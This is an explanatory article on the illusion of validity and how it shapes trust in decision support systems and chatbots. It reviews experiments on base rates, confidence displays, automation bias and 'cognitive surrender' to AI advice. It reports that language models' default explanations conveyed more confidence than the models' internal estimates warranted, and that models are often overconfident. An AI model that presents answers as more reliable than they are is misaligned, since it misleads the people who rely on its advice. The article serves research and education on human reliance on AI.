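# The illusion of validity in automated decision support, and checklists and comparison protocols as a remedy

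## What is the illusion of validity?

The illusion of validity is unwarranted confidence in a prediction, produced by a good fit between the evidence and the predicted outcome. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky brought the term into the research literature in the early 1970s, using it in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) for people's tendency to feel very confident in highly fallible judgments. Tversky and Kahneman's report *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973) gives the example of a man whose description matches the stereotype of a librarian. People feel sure he is a librarian, even when the description is thin, unreliable or years out of date. "Validity" here means *predictive validity*, or how closely predictions track what later happens. Psychologists often measure it as a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

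The idea comes from research on people judging other people, but it also applies to anyone who uses a *decision support system*, which is software that gives a recommendation, score or alert to a person who makes the final decision. A doctor reading an infection alert and a loan officer reading a credit score both have to decide how far to trust it. One proposed safeguard is to require written steps before they act, such as a checklist or a comparison. Whether that could work depends on what causes the misplaced confidence.

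### Judging likelihood by resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation starts with *representativeness*, their name for the habit of judging how likely an outcome is by how much it resembles the evidence. This often works, since likely outcomes frequently resemble the evidence. It goes wrong because some factors that strongly affect likelihood have no effect on resemblance.

Their best-known demonstration used an invented student, Tom W. A short sketch described him as intelligent but uncreative, fond of order, and a dull writer who liked corny puns and had little sympathy for other people. One group of 65 people ranked nine graduate fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. A second group of 69 estimated the share of all graduate students in each field. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each one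 now. This group also learned that a psychologist had written the sketch during Tom's last year of high school, based on projective tests (in which a psychologist infers personality from a person's responses to ambiguous material).

The likelihood rankings correlated at .97 with the similarity rankings and at −.65 with the estimated sizes of the fields, so the students tended to rank smaller fields as more likely. The size of a field is its *base rate*, which is how common an outcome is in the relevant group before anyone considers the details of the case. The second group estimated that 20% of graduate students were in humanities and education and 7% were in computer science, odds of about 3 to 1. Yet more than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education.

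A strong enough description could justify that answer, but the psychology students did not believe they had one. When Kahneman and Tversky asked how often predictions from projective tests would pick the right field, the median estimate was 23%. The students relied on the evidence even though they distrusted it. An earlier draft, Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972), describes a follow-up in which the students read that Tom was training to teach handicapped children and had to explain how this fitted his personality. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be wrong. Most found something in it, such as his "deep moral sense", that fitted the new fact.

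A second experiment stated the base rate outright. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that a set of descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that it covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for combining a base rate with evidence, the odds that a man is an engineer equal the prior odds (30/70 or 70/30) multiplied by the strength of the description. That strength is the same for both groups, so the second group's odds should have been (7/3) ÷ (3/7), or 5.44, times the first group's. An answer of 50% in the first group corresponds to about 84% in the second. The average answer was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

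One of the five descriptions, of a man named Dick, was written to give no information about his job. The median answer was 50% in both groups. When people had no description at all, they gave the correct 30% and 70%, so the uninformative description made their answers less accurate.

People who predict by resemblance also fail to consider how far ahead they are predicting. In a thesis experiment that Kahneman and Tversky describe, students read accounts of a single practice lesson by a trainee teacher. Some rated the lesson, while others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, although a lot can happen to a teacher in five years. A prediction should stay closer to the average when the evidence is weaker, but the students used their impression of the lesson as their prediction.

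### Where the feeling of confidence comes from

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people's predictions and their confidence in them both depend on how well an outcome fits the evidence. The better the chosen outcome fits compared with the alternatives, the more confident people feel. Consistent evidence makes for a better fit, so it raises confidence. In their example, people predict a B average more confidently from two B grades than from an A and a C. Both pairs have the same average and support the same prediction, but the A and the C give a less consistent picture of the student.

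One of their experiments tested how much information about accuracy changes people's confidence. Two groups read five sketches of ninth-grade boys and predicted each boy's later field of study. The experimenters told one group that students like them got about 55% of such predictions right, and told the other group 27%. When asked for the probability that their own first choice was correct, the first group gave an average of .70 and the second .56. The stated accuracy differed by 28 points, but confidence differed by only 14, and the second group still thought, on average, that their first choice was more likely right than wrong.

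The second group expected low accuracy and should therefore have relied more on the base rates, but its predictions showed no clear shift toward them. The average correlation between rankings and base rates was .16 in the second group and .13 in the other, a difference well within chance. This adds to the Tom W. result by showing that bad news about accuracy lowered people's expectations without changing their predictions.

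The illusion of validity is worse for extreme predictions. Confidence tends to follow a J-shaped curve, highest for predictions of outstanding success, lower for utter failure and lowest for mediocrity. Extreme predictions also have the largest errors, because people do not adjust them toward the average as they should.

### Why agreeing evidence can mislead

How much a second piece of evidence adds to the first depends on whether it carries anything new, and a simple formula gives the amount. But people naturally think that two pieces of evidence that agree are better than two that don't.

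Take two cues, say two test scores, each with predictive validity *r*, and let *c* be the correlation between them. Put the cues and the outcome on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because the cues are equally good, the best linear combination simply adds them together. The sum has a covariance of 2*r* with the outcome and a variance of 2 + 2*c*. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variance gives the squared validity of the pair:

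R² = (2*r*)² / (2 + 2*c*) = 2*r*² / (1 + *c*)

Suppose two cues each correlate 0.4 with the outcome (*r* = 0.4). If the cues are independent of each other (*c* = 0), their combined correlation with the outcome, R, is 0.57. If they correlate 0.8 with each other (*c* = 0.8), R is 0.42, hardly better than the 0.40 that either cue gives alone, because the second cue mostly repeats the first. But correlated cues also agree more often, and people find agreement convincing.

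Kahneman and Tversky tested this by asking people to predict college grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. They told the subjects that all four tests were equally good predictors, but that the tests in one pair were highly correlated and those in the other were not. For half of the subjects, the correlated tests were creative thinking and symbolic ability, and the uncorrelated tests were mental flexibility and systematic reasoning. The other half saw the labels reversed, so the names of the tests could not explain the result. People were more confident with the correlated pair across the whole range of predicted grades, even though the uncorrelated pair allows more accurate predictions. The difference in confidence is statistically strong (*t* = 4.80), though the paper does not give its size.

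Trusting a prediction more when the cues agree is sometimes reasonable. In the standard linear model, the expected error is the same whether or not the cues agree in a particular case, so the A and the C are as good a basis for prediction as the two Bs. But that model doesn't account for a cue that sometimes breaks down completely, like a loose sensor. When breakdowns happen, disagreement is a useful warning and agreement is some reassurance. This holds only if the cues can fail separately, because two readings from the same loose sensor will agree perfectly.

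### The officers on the obstacle field

Kahneman had experienced the illusion himself long before the experiments. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, Kahneman (2011) recalls helping to assess candidates for officer training during his national service in the psychology branch of the Israeli army. In one test, eight soldiers who did not know each other had to get a long log and the whole group over a wall about six feet high. They had to start again if the log touched the ground or the wall, or if anyone touched the wall. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who sulked, and who gave up. Each man's true nature seemed to show under the strain, and the assessors felt completely sure of their grades when their observations formed a consistent picture.

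Every few months the assessors compared their grades with the evaluations of commanders at the training school. Their forecasts were "better than blind guesses, but not by much". This depressed them for a while, but when the next batch of candidates lifted the log, the assessors found them just as easy to read as the last. According to Kahneman, the poor results had no effect on how the assessors judged new candidates and "very little effect" on their confidence. This reminded him of visual illusions, which persist even when people know about them, so he named it the illusion of validity.

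This is a recollection from many decades later, and nobody measured the assessors' confidence at the time. The 1973 paper has firmer data from the same army and reports somewhat better accuracy. Experienced officers on the selection board predicted the final training-school grades of more than 200 successful candidates. They knew from research that their predictive validity was about .20 to .40. With validity that low, their predictions should have clustered near the average, with only 20 to 40 percent of the spread of the real grades. Instead, although the officers predicted too few failures, their predictions were otherwise spread almost exactly as widely as the real grades, which would make sense only if they could predict the grades almost perfectly.

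Kahneman describes a similar case in finance, where he examined eight years of results for some 25 wealth advisers at one firm and correlated their rankings between every pair of years. The average of the 28 correlations was .01, so an adviser's results in one year did not predict the next year's. The firm's directors, who based bonuses on these results, did not dispute the finding and, as far as he could tell, went on as before. This is weaker evidence of the illusion than the obstacle field case, because the directors and advisers had money and pride at stake, while the young psychologists had much less reason to cling to their forecasts.

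Awareness seems to be a weak remedy. Kahneman warned readers that reading his article would not reduce their confidence in future judgments, and the physicist Freeman Dyson, in *How to Dispel Your Illusions*, reports that Kahneman still experienced the illusion after fifty years of warning others. But people can feel the illusion without acting on it. Tversky and Kahneman compared it to judging distance. Hills look closer on a clear day, even to a climber who knows about this effect, but the climber can still allow for a longer walk.

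So the more promising remedies change how people make the decision, without trying to change their feeling of confidence. Kahneman tells Duke in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman* that he later had army interviewers complete six separate ratings before forming an overall judgment. Other psychologists wanted a statistical formula to combine the evidence.

### Accuracy, displayed confidence and felt confidence

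When people use a decision support system, confidence and accuracy can differ in more ways, because the system's accuracy, the confidence it displays and the user's own confidence need not match. Only a comparison with outcomes can establish the system's accuracy. The system may display its confidence, for example as "95%" or a red bar. The user's confidence depends on that display and on everything else the user has seen of the case.

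The quality of a displayed confidence depends on its calibration and its discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. In a well-calibrated system, nine in ten of the recommendations shown at 90% are correct. *Discrimination* is the degree to which confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose three systems each name the most likely of several diagnoses for the same 200 patients, and each is right in 130 cases, or 65%. They differ only in the confidence they display.

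| System | 100 clearer cases | 100 harder cases | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | shows 80%, 80 right | shows 50%, 50 right | 68% | 59% |
| B | shows 65%, 80 right | shows 65%, 50 right | 65% | 65% |
| C | shows 95%, 80 right | shows 65%, 50 right | 83% | 74% |

System A is well calibrated and discriminates between clearer and harder cases, so a doctor who sees 50% knows to look harder. System B is also calibrated, since it shows 65% for every case and is right 65% of the time, but it doesn't help the doctor decide which patients need a second look. System C discriminates exactly as well as A but overstates its accuracy by 15 points everywhere. Its makers can correct the scale if they notice the error. B is harder to repair because its display lacks the information needed to tell its cases apart.

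The illusion of validity concerns the third quantity, what the user feels. It can arise even when the displayed probability is accurate. Suppose System A shows 50% for pneumonia, and the patient looks like a textbook case. The doctor may feel nearly certain, because the recommendation fits the patient's presentation and feels like a second opinion. The two-cue formula suggests that this agreement may add little validity. If the doctor's impression and the system's score each have a validity of 0.4, and they correlate at 0.8 because both rest largely on the same chart, combining them raises the validity from 0.40 to 0.42.

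This last step is an inference from the classic experiments, which did not involve software. As Kahneman and Tversky pointed out, the experiments also used invented cases, collected few judgments per person, and gave no feedback on outcomes. A clinician who sees alerts every day judges many real cases and can, at least in principle, learn how they turned out.

### Overconfidence and automation bias

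Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy for any reason, such as vanity or a selective memory for past successes. The illusion of validity is narrower because it has a specific cause, the fit between the evidence and the prediction. Researchers can test for it by making the evidence more coherent without making it more accurate, and seeing whether confidence rises. The experiment with the paired aptitude tests did this and found that people were more confident when the evidence was less accurate. It did not show that they were overconfident on average. In the table's terms, the illusion can damage discrimination as well as calibration.

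Some strong intuitions are reliable. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that the likely quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. A chess master's confidence in a move therefore deserves more trust than a stock picker's confidence in a share, though the two may feel the same to the people who have them.

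*Automation bias* is acting on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, when available evidence contradicts it. Because it is a behavior and the illusion of validity is a feeling, either can occur without the other. A tired nurse may follow an alert she doubts, because checking takes time and she could be blamed for ignoring the alert. The assessors on the obstacle field had the illusion without using a machine. The illusion can also lead a user to reject a machine's recommendation, if the user's own account of the case is more coherent.

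The difference matters when designing any written procedure. In automation bias, contrary evidence is available, and a step that sends the user to look for it has a fair chance of exposing the error. But in the illusion of validity, everything the user can see may already agree. The user could then tick every item on a checklist that asks only whether the findings support the recommendation, and would end up more confident than before.

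## Why does a confident recommendation from a machine feel reliable?

A machine's recommendation often comes with a percentage, a colored bar, a paragraph of reasons or just well-written sentences, and each gives the user more material that can fit together. A decision support system gives its user a ready-made, consistent picture, whereas the assessors on the obstacle field had to build their own picture of each candidate.

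If a nurse sees an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, she may check it against the patient and find a fever and a fast pulse, which match. If Kahneman and Tversky are right that this kind of fit produces confidence, she now feels sure of the diagnosis. She then treats her own confidence as a sign that the alert is reliable, without considering how often such alerts are correct. A display of "94%", or a fluent paragraph that mentions the fever and the pulse, makes the match look even better.

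This sequence is a reconstruction. Experimenters have tested its steps separately, some by removing the machine's accuracy altogether and others by changing the confidence it displays.

### A mood meter that ran on chance

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three events that had affected them emotionally in the past three days. A gauge on the page moved as they typed, and a caption described it as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was. In fact it moved at random with each word longer than four characters. Skipping short words such as "the" made the program seem to pick out the meaningful ones.

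The participants' median rating of the meter was 5 on a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Many had tested it by typing happy or sad words, which should have shown them it was inaccurate. One saw the gauge rise at "father" and "trust" and concluded that the algorithm associated family with good things. Another excused a poor match with "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as if the meter could detect their real feelings behind the text. Like the psychology students who found a "deep moral sense" in the sketch of Tom W., these participants adjusted their explanations instead of doubting the source.

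A sample of twelve is too small to show how common this is, and four of the twelve were the researchers' contacts, who tried out successive versions of the meter. Still, the participants were judging their own moods, and they had better evidence about those than any meter could provide.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people invented predictions about their own investing and attributed them to AI, astrology or personality psychology. The study's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree who received a favorable prediction, rated the validity of the AI prediction at an estimated 5.10 out of 7. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower. People who received an unfavorable prediction rated its validity 1.19 points lower than people who received a favorable one, although both were equally baseless.

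### Too much displayed, or too much read

A user can become too confident because the system displays too much confidence, or because the user reads too much into an accurate display. Suppose a doctor and a system each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumor. The doctor alone is right 70% of the time, the system is right with probability *q*, and they make their errors independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the system is

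0.3*q* / (0.3*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*))

Suppose a doctor who is right 70% of the time disagrees with the system on a yes-or-no diagnosis, and their errors are independent. If the system is right 90% of the time, the chance that it is right in this case is 79%, and the doctor should accept its answer. If the system is right 60% of the time, the chance is 39%, and she should keep her own.

If the system instead displays 90% on cases where it is right only 60% of the time, the doctor gives way and is usually wrong to do so. She makes the same mistake if the system correctly displays 60% but she treats the answer as nearly certain because it came from a computer and reads well. Correcting the displayed number fixes only the first problem. The two can also occur together, when a user treats a number that is already too high as even higher.

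### Confident labels on wrong answers

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied the first fault by controlling the display. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers scripted the system to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. People working alone in a pilot study had solved only about 26%, so following the advice was sensible on average.

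The researchers called a confidence label well calibrated if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration in the usual sense. The labels matched the answers in this way on eight puzzles, were misleading on seven, and were medium on the other five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from first to final answer on the puzzles with matching labels, but by only 2 points on those with misleading ones.

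Fregosi and colleagues also measured the harm done by each kind of advice. When the advice was wrong, they compared how many people gave up a correct first answer with how many kept it. When the advice was right, they compared how many people kept a wrong first answer with how many switched. Both measures are odds ratios, and a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

| Displayed confidence | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Kept a wrong answer after right advice |
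|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

Wrong advice did about three times as much damage when it was labeled high-confidence as when it was labeled low-confidence. The labels had an even larger effect on correct advice, which people mostly rejected when the system displayed low confidence. Understating a system's confidence can therefore do as much harm as overstating it.

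The labels were almost useless overall, pointing the right way on eight puzzles and the wrong way on seven, but participants still used them. They also rated the advice as more useful when its label was high (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it was low (1.87). Whether the label was suitable or misleading made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). Fregosi and colleagues take this smaller difference as a sign that people partly sensed when a label did not fit. That may be so, but the confidence displayed affected their ratings more than whether it was justified.

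Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference between 20 points and 2 points may come from the puzzles themselves.

### What fluent prose adds

Many systems display no confidence score. A chatbot's answer conveys confidence through its wording, which may reflect little of the model's internal information about how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in the answers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) with the models' internal confidence. They call the difference the *calibration gap*. They also compared how well people's confidence and the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and call that difference the *discrimination gap*.

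People tended to overestimate how accurate the models' answers were when they read the default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Adjusting the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence narrowed both gaps between people's confidence and the answers' accuracy.

This result shows both faults. The default wording left out uncertainty that was present in the model's internal confidence, which is a fault of the display. Length also influenced readers, which is a fault of reading because the extra sentences were no evidence of accuracy. A long, orderly answer resembles one from someone who knows the subject, so people may have been judging by resemblance here too.

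Designers often add explanations in the hope that users will spot the bad recommendations, but the evidence for this is weak:

- Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found no clear benefit from explanations of how each attribute of a case had contributed to the model's prediction.
- Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) told people that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Explaining why the aid might err nonetheless increased their trust in it, according to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*
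- In an experiment with 118 students, Peter Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, found that a written justification did not significantly change how much weight they gave to advice. Neither did the correctness of the advice.

So explanations do not always raise trust, and they did not help people tell good advice from bad. People's reported trust is also a poor guide to whether they follow advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to predict which university students would drop out, with help from a simulated AI system. Reported trust correlated only weakly with how often participants followed the system's advice.

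### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that the answer replaces the person's own thinking. They contrast this with deliberately handing over a defined task, as when someone uses a calculator.

The pooled analysis of the three experiments covers 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5.

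In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) on each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the obvious but wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short rationale. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

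| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, advice right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, advice wrong | 31.5% |

The rate of 79.8% exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because some of the people who followed its wrong answers would have made the same mistakes unaided. Those answers were the ones that come to mind anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is the better measure, because access to the chatbot and the problems it got wrong were both assigned at random. That drop is an average over all the problems, including those where people never opened the chat. If an unopened chat had no effect, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the problems where people did open it.

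This experiment closely resembles the paired aptitude tests because the chatbot's errors match people's intuitions. Someone who first thinks "10 cents" and then reads a tidy argument for 10 cents has two cues that agree, but both are wrong for the same reason.

People's confidence rose more than their accuracy when they used the chatbot. Those with the chatbot were 77.0% confident in their answers overall, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Their accuracy averaged about 51% across right and wrong advice, about five points better than working alone. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

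In the second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced accuracy whether the advice was right or wrong. In the third, some participants received money for correct answers and learned after each problem whether they had been right. When they opened the chat and its advice was wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants without pay or feedback. But they still did worse with wrong advice than with no advice, scoring 45.5% on all problems with wrong advice and 64.2% on a problem with no chatbot.

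The third experiment also recorded confidence for each problem. Confidence was no lower when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, a failure of discrimination. It was still somewhat informative, since a 10-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

It is harder to tell whether people really surrendered. Shaw and Nave infer a lack of scrutiny from the high rates of following, but people who check the argument and miss the flaw also follow the advice. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test resisted wrong advice more often. They may have checked more often, or they may have been better at finding the flaw when they checked. Nobody had told the participants that the chatbot was wrong half the time, so a fair degree of trust was understandable. Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a statistically better system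 can be the best choice.

### Losing the option of not knowing

A person who doesn't know the answer to a question can decline to give one, and in many jobs that is the right response. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer any of the difficult questions they were given. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI advice would be wrong.

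With access to AI, people almost never said "I don't know", whether they asked for the advice or the screen displayed it automatically. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the share of people who declined to answer fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones helped a little. ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident* reports that, with those incentives, 8% declined to answer and accuracy was 16%, both still far below the levels without AI.

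Accuracy fell partly because all the advice was wrong, so the size of the fall doesn't show how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more informative, because before the advice appeared, many people recognized that they did not know. A fluent answer added nothing to their knowledge, but it gave them something definite to assess, and apparently it seemed good enough to accept.

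The Birchtree blog post *Validate those AI answers, people* raises the fair objection that people might also trust inaccurate articles written by humans without checking them. Peter Zhang's experiment gives this some support, since his students gave about the same weight to advice whether it came from an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert". Fluent answers in general may therefore seem reliable, though a chatbot can supply one to nearly any question in seconds.

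### Evidence overlooked and evidence discounted

In all these experiments, people could have discovered the machine's error by working harder on the problem. In professional work, the evidence against the machine is often right in front of them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists who read mammograms with a decision support system. Jovchevski and colleagues report that its wrong recommendations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy at every level of experience, and that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the system.

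Every reader could see the image, so the recommendation must have changed either how they examined it or how they judged what they saw. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish these two effects. In *weak automation bias*, the user follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. For example, a radiologist might see the recommendation "benign" and search the image less carefully. In *strong automation bias*, the user has seen the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. The radiologist might notice a cluster of white specks that looks malignant to her but still record "benign" because the system did.

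One explanation for relying too much on a machine is that people save effort by using its cue as a shortcut instead of searching for information. This also explains why a machine's silence can mislead, as when a pilot fails to notice that the aircraft is drifting off its altitude because no alarm has sounded. Another explanation is that people believe the machine is more capable than it is. This better explains why people dismiss evidence they already have, since wanting to save effort would give them no reason to do so.

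People seem to follow a machine's advice mainly to save effort when checking it is laborious, and mainly out of trust when the evidence is easy to see. Skitka and colleagues (2000), whom Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, found only a weak link between believing that computers are superior and wrongly following their advice. In earlier work by the same group, where all the relevant data were easy to see, that belief strongly predicted compliance.

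Jovchevski and colleagues' account of the mammography result does not show which form occurred. To tell, researchers need to know whether people checked, or what they thought before the machine answered. Two other studies in the review provide this information.

Lyell and colleagues (2017) had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect decision support increased errors of omission (failing to act because the system gave no prompt) by 33.3% and errors of commission (acting on a wrong prompt) by 65.8%, compared with no support. The students also looked up less of the information they could have used to verify the advice.

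Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts abandoned their own independent assessment in favor of the AI's. The change improved 29 of these estimates. In the other 38, the experts gave up a correct assessment for wrong advice, and Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38, about 7% of the total, as strong automation bias. Time pressure made such errors larger but not more frequent.

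Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however unsure the user feels. This is their reply to the objection that an expert who doubts her own estimate may be right to defer to a system that has worked well for her. They imagine a loan officer who judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy, but without much confidence. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contain too few people with this pattern of work, but he defers because the system is usually accurate.

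The loan officer is a convincing case because of what he knew before he decided, but the pathology count is less convincing because it uses outcomes. Even a sensible policy of deferring to the machine will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, and to count only those cases as bias is to judge the expert by hindsight. Of the 67 changes, 57% made the estimate worse, which is too close to an even split to show that deferring was a bad policy.

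Better evidence for the strong form comes from a game that Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) devised, which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe. Players studied another player's past choices, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then received advice. Without advice, 6% of those who had judged cooperation very unlikely chose to cooperate. With AI advice to cooperate, 44% did, so many players dropped a firm view. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. This difference between AI and expert conflicts with Peter Zhang's result, so the machine label probably matters more in some tasks than in others.

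The illusion of validity fits the weak form better than the strong form. In the weak form, an answer that agrees with the first few things a user notices feels complete, so the user stops looking before finding anything that contradicts it. In the strong form, the evidence already conflicts with the answer, and the user is more likely to accept it because of the machine's reputation than because the case seems coherent.

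### When a confident system deserves trust

Users can reasonably trust a confident system when someone has compared its displayed confidence with outcomes in similar cases and found that they match. Users also need a reason to think the present case resembles those. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on a task they cannot check, or could check only with unreasonable effort.

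Telling users about a system's record can help. In an experiment reported in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read game show transcripts and tried to tell truth from lies. A low-quality AI adviser made them perform worse than they would have unaided when they did not know how good it was. Their performance recovered once they learned its true effectiveness, and a high-quality adviser helped with or without this information. By contrast, the students in Kahneman and Tversky's study did not change their predictions when they heard that such predictions were usually wrong. Perhaps people find it easier to discount an adviser than their own impressions.

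A well-calibrated confidence display does not guarantee better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had 72 people predict whether individuals in census data earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model that was about 84% accurate. Some saw a message stating how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people, and these figures closely matched the real frequencies. The messages helped people trust the model in the right cases, but this was not enough to improve their decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people must also have knowledge the model lacks, so that they can correct its errors.

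Language models' stated confidence is less dependable. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, review earlier work in which a model's stated confidence could predict whether its answer was correct. That work also found that models are often overconfident, and that the quality of their estimates varies with the model, the task and the way the user asks. The papers cited for overconfidence date from 2024, so they do not show how well 2026 models are calibrated. The variation between models and tasks is reason enough to check a model on a given task before relying on its percentages.

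Such a check requires known answers, and many recommendations, such as which of two suppliers to choose, have none. Vardi and Sedoc propose testing how well a recommendation holds up. They put the same question to the model repeatedly, then reorder or reword the options, then add plausible details, and finally move the question to a broader or related setting. A recommendation that changes in either of the first two tests gets no support, however confident the model sounded. They tried this on 100 choices between two options, covering 22 topics. Independent human judges agreed more with recommendations that survived more tests, and this relationship was significant for six of the seven models. The tests captured information missing from the models' stated confidence.

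Getting the same answer when a question is reworded is weaker evidence than a record of outcomes, because a model can repeat the same error under every rewording, and human judges can make it too.

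## Why does experience with a system not correct the illusion?

People who use a decision support system every day see hundreds of recommendations and learn how some of them turned out, but this experience often fails to bring their confidence into line with the system's accuracy. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth gave two reasons. People's decisions determine which outcomes they see, and those outcomes can look good for reasons unrelated to the quality of the judgment.

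### A worthless tool with a 90% success rate

Einhorn and Hogarth's model covers judgments that lead to a choice, such as whom to hire, and that people later evaluate by the results. For example, a loan office has 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default, though nobody knows which. The office approves 100 of them using a scoring tool with no predictive validity, so those 100 are in effect a random draw. On average, the results are as follows.

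| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Rejected | 810 | 90 | 900 |

The repayment rate is 90% in both rows, so the tool has added nothing. But people who never received a loan have no repayment record, so the office sees only the top row. It sees 90 in 100 loans repaid and credits the tool.

The high base rate makes the top row look good. If only 20% of applicants would repay, the same tool would produce 80 defaults in 100 loans, and the office would soon stop using it. Experience can therefore expose a worthless tool when success is rare, but not when it is common. Even a tool that chose slightly worse than chance would look respectable if 85 of the 100 applicants it approved repaid, because the office would not see that 91% of those it rejected would have repaid.

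The share of applicants that the office accepts also affects the record. If a tool has some validity, accepting only the highest scorers raises the repayment rate. An office can therefore improve its visible results by becoming stricter, without improving the tool. This harms the applicants it turns away who would have repaid, and they do not appear in its figures.

People seldom look for the missing row. In a later review, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) noted that people tend to remember outcomes as counts rather than proportions, because a proportion requires attention to the times when something did not happen. They linked this to people's tendency not to look for evidence against their beliefs. A manager can easily recall dozens of repaid loans but has no reason to think about the 810 loans the office never made.

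### When the decision changes the outcome

So far the office has only observed whether borrowers repay, without affecting it. Now it also gives each approved borrower payment reminders and help with budgeting, which prevent half of the defaults. The number of borrowers who repay rises from 90 to 95 in 100.

This extra success can mislead even a careful manager. She learns that similar borrowers elsewhere repay 90% of the time, compares this with her own borrowers' 95%, and concludes that the tool has halved the default rate, when the reminders and budgeting help caused the whole drop. To discover this, she would have to lend to a random sample of the rejected applicants, give them the same help, and see that they also repay 95% of the time.

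Einhorn and Hogarth illustrate the same problem with a waiter who believes he can predict which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, they tip well, and his belief looks correct. He could test it by serving some of the expected good tippers badly and some of the expected poor tippers well. But if his belief is right, the test will cost him tips. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understood this problem would necessarily run the test. The loan office has a similar reason to avoid lending to people its tool has rejected.

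A harmful action can also make a prediction come true. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* retells the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease he had predicted.

### When a recommendation decides which cases anyone checks

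Many automated systems determine which cases people investigate, treat or record. If an insurer's software flags certain claims as suspicious and investigators look only at those, all the fraud they find will be in flagged claims. The software will seem good at finding fraud, no matter how much it misses in the claims nobody opens.

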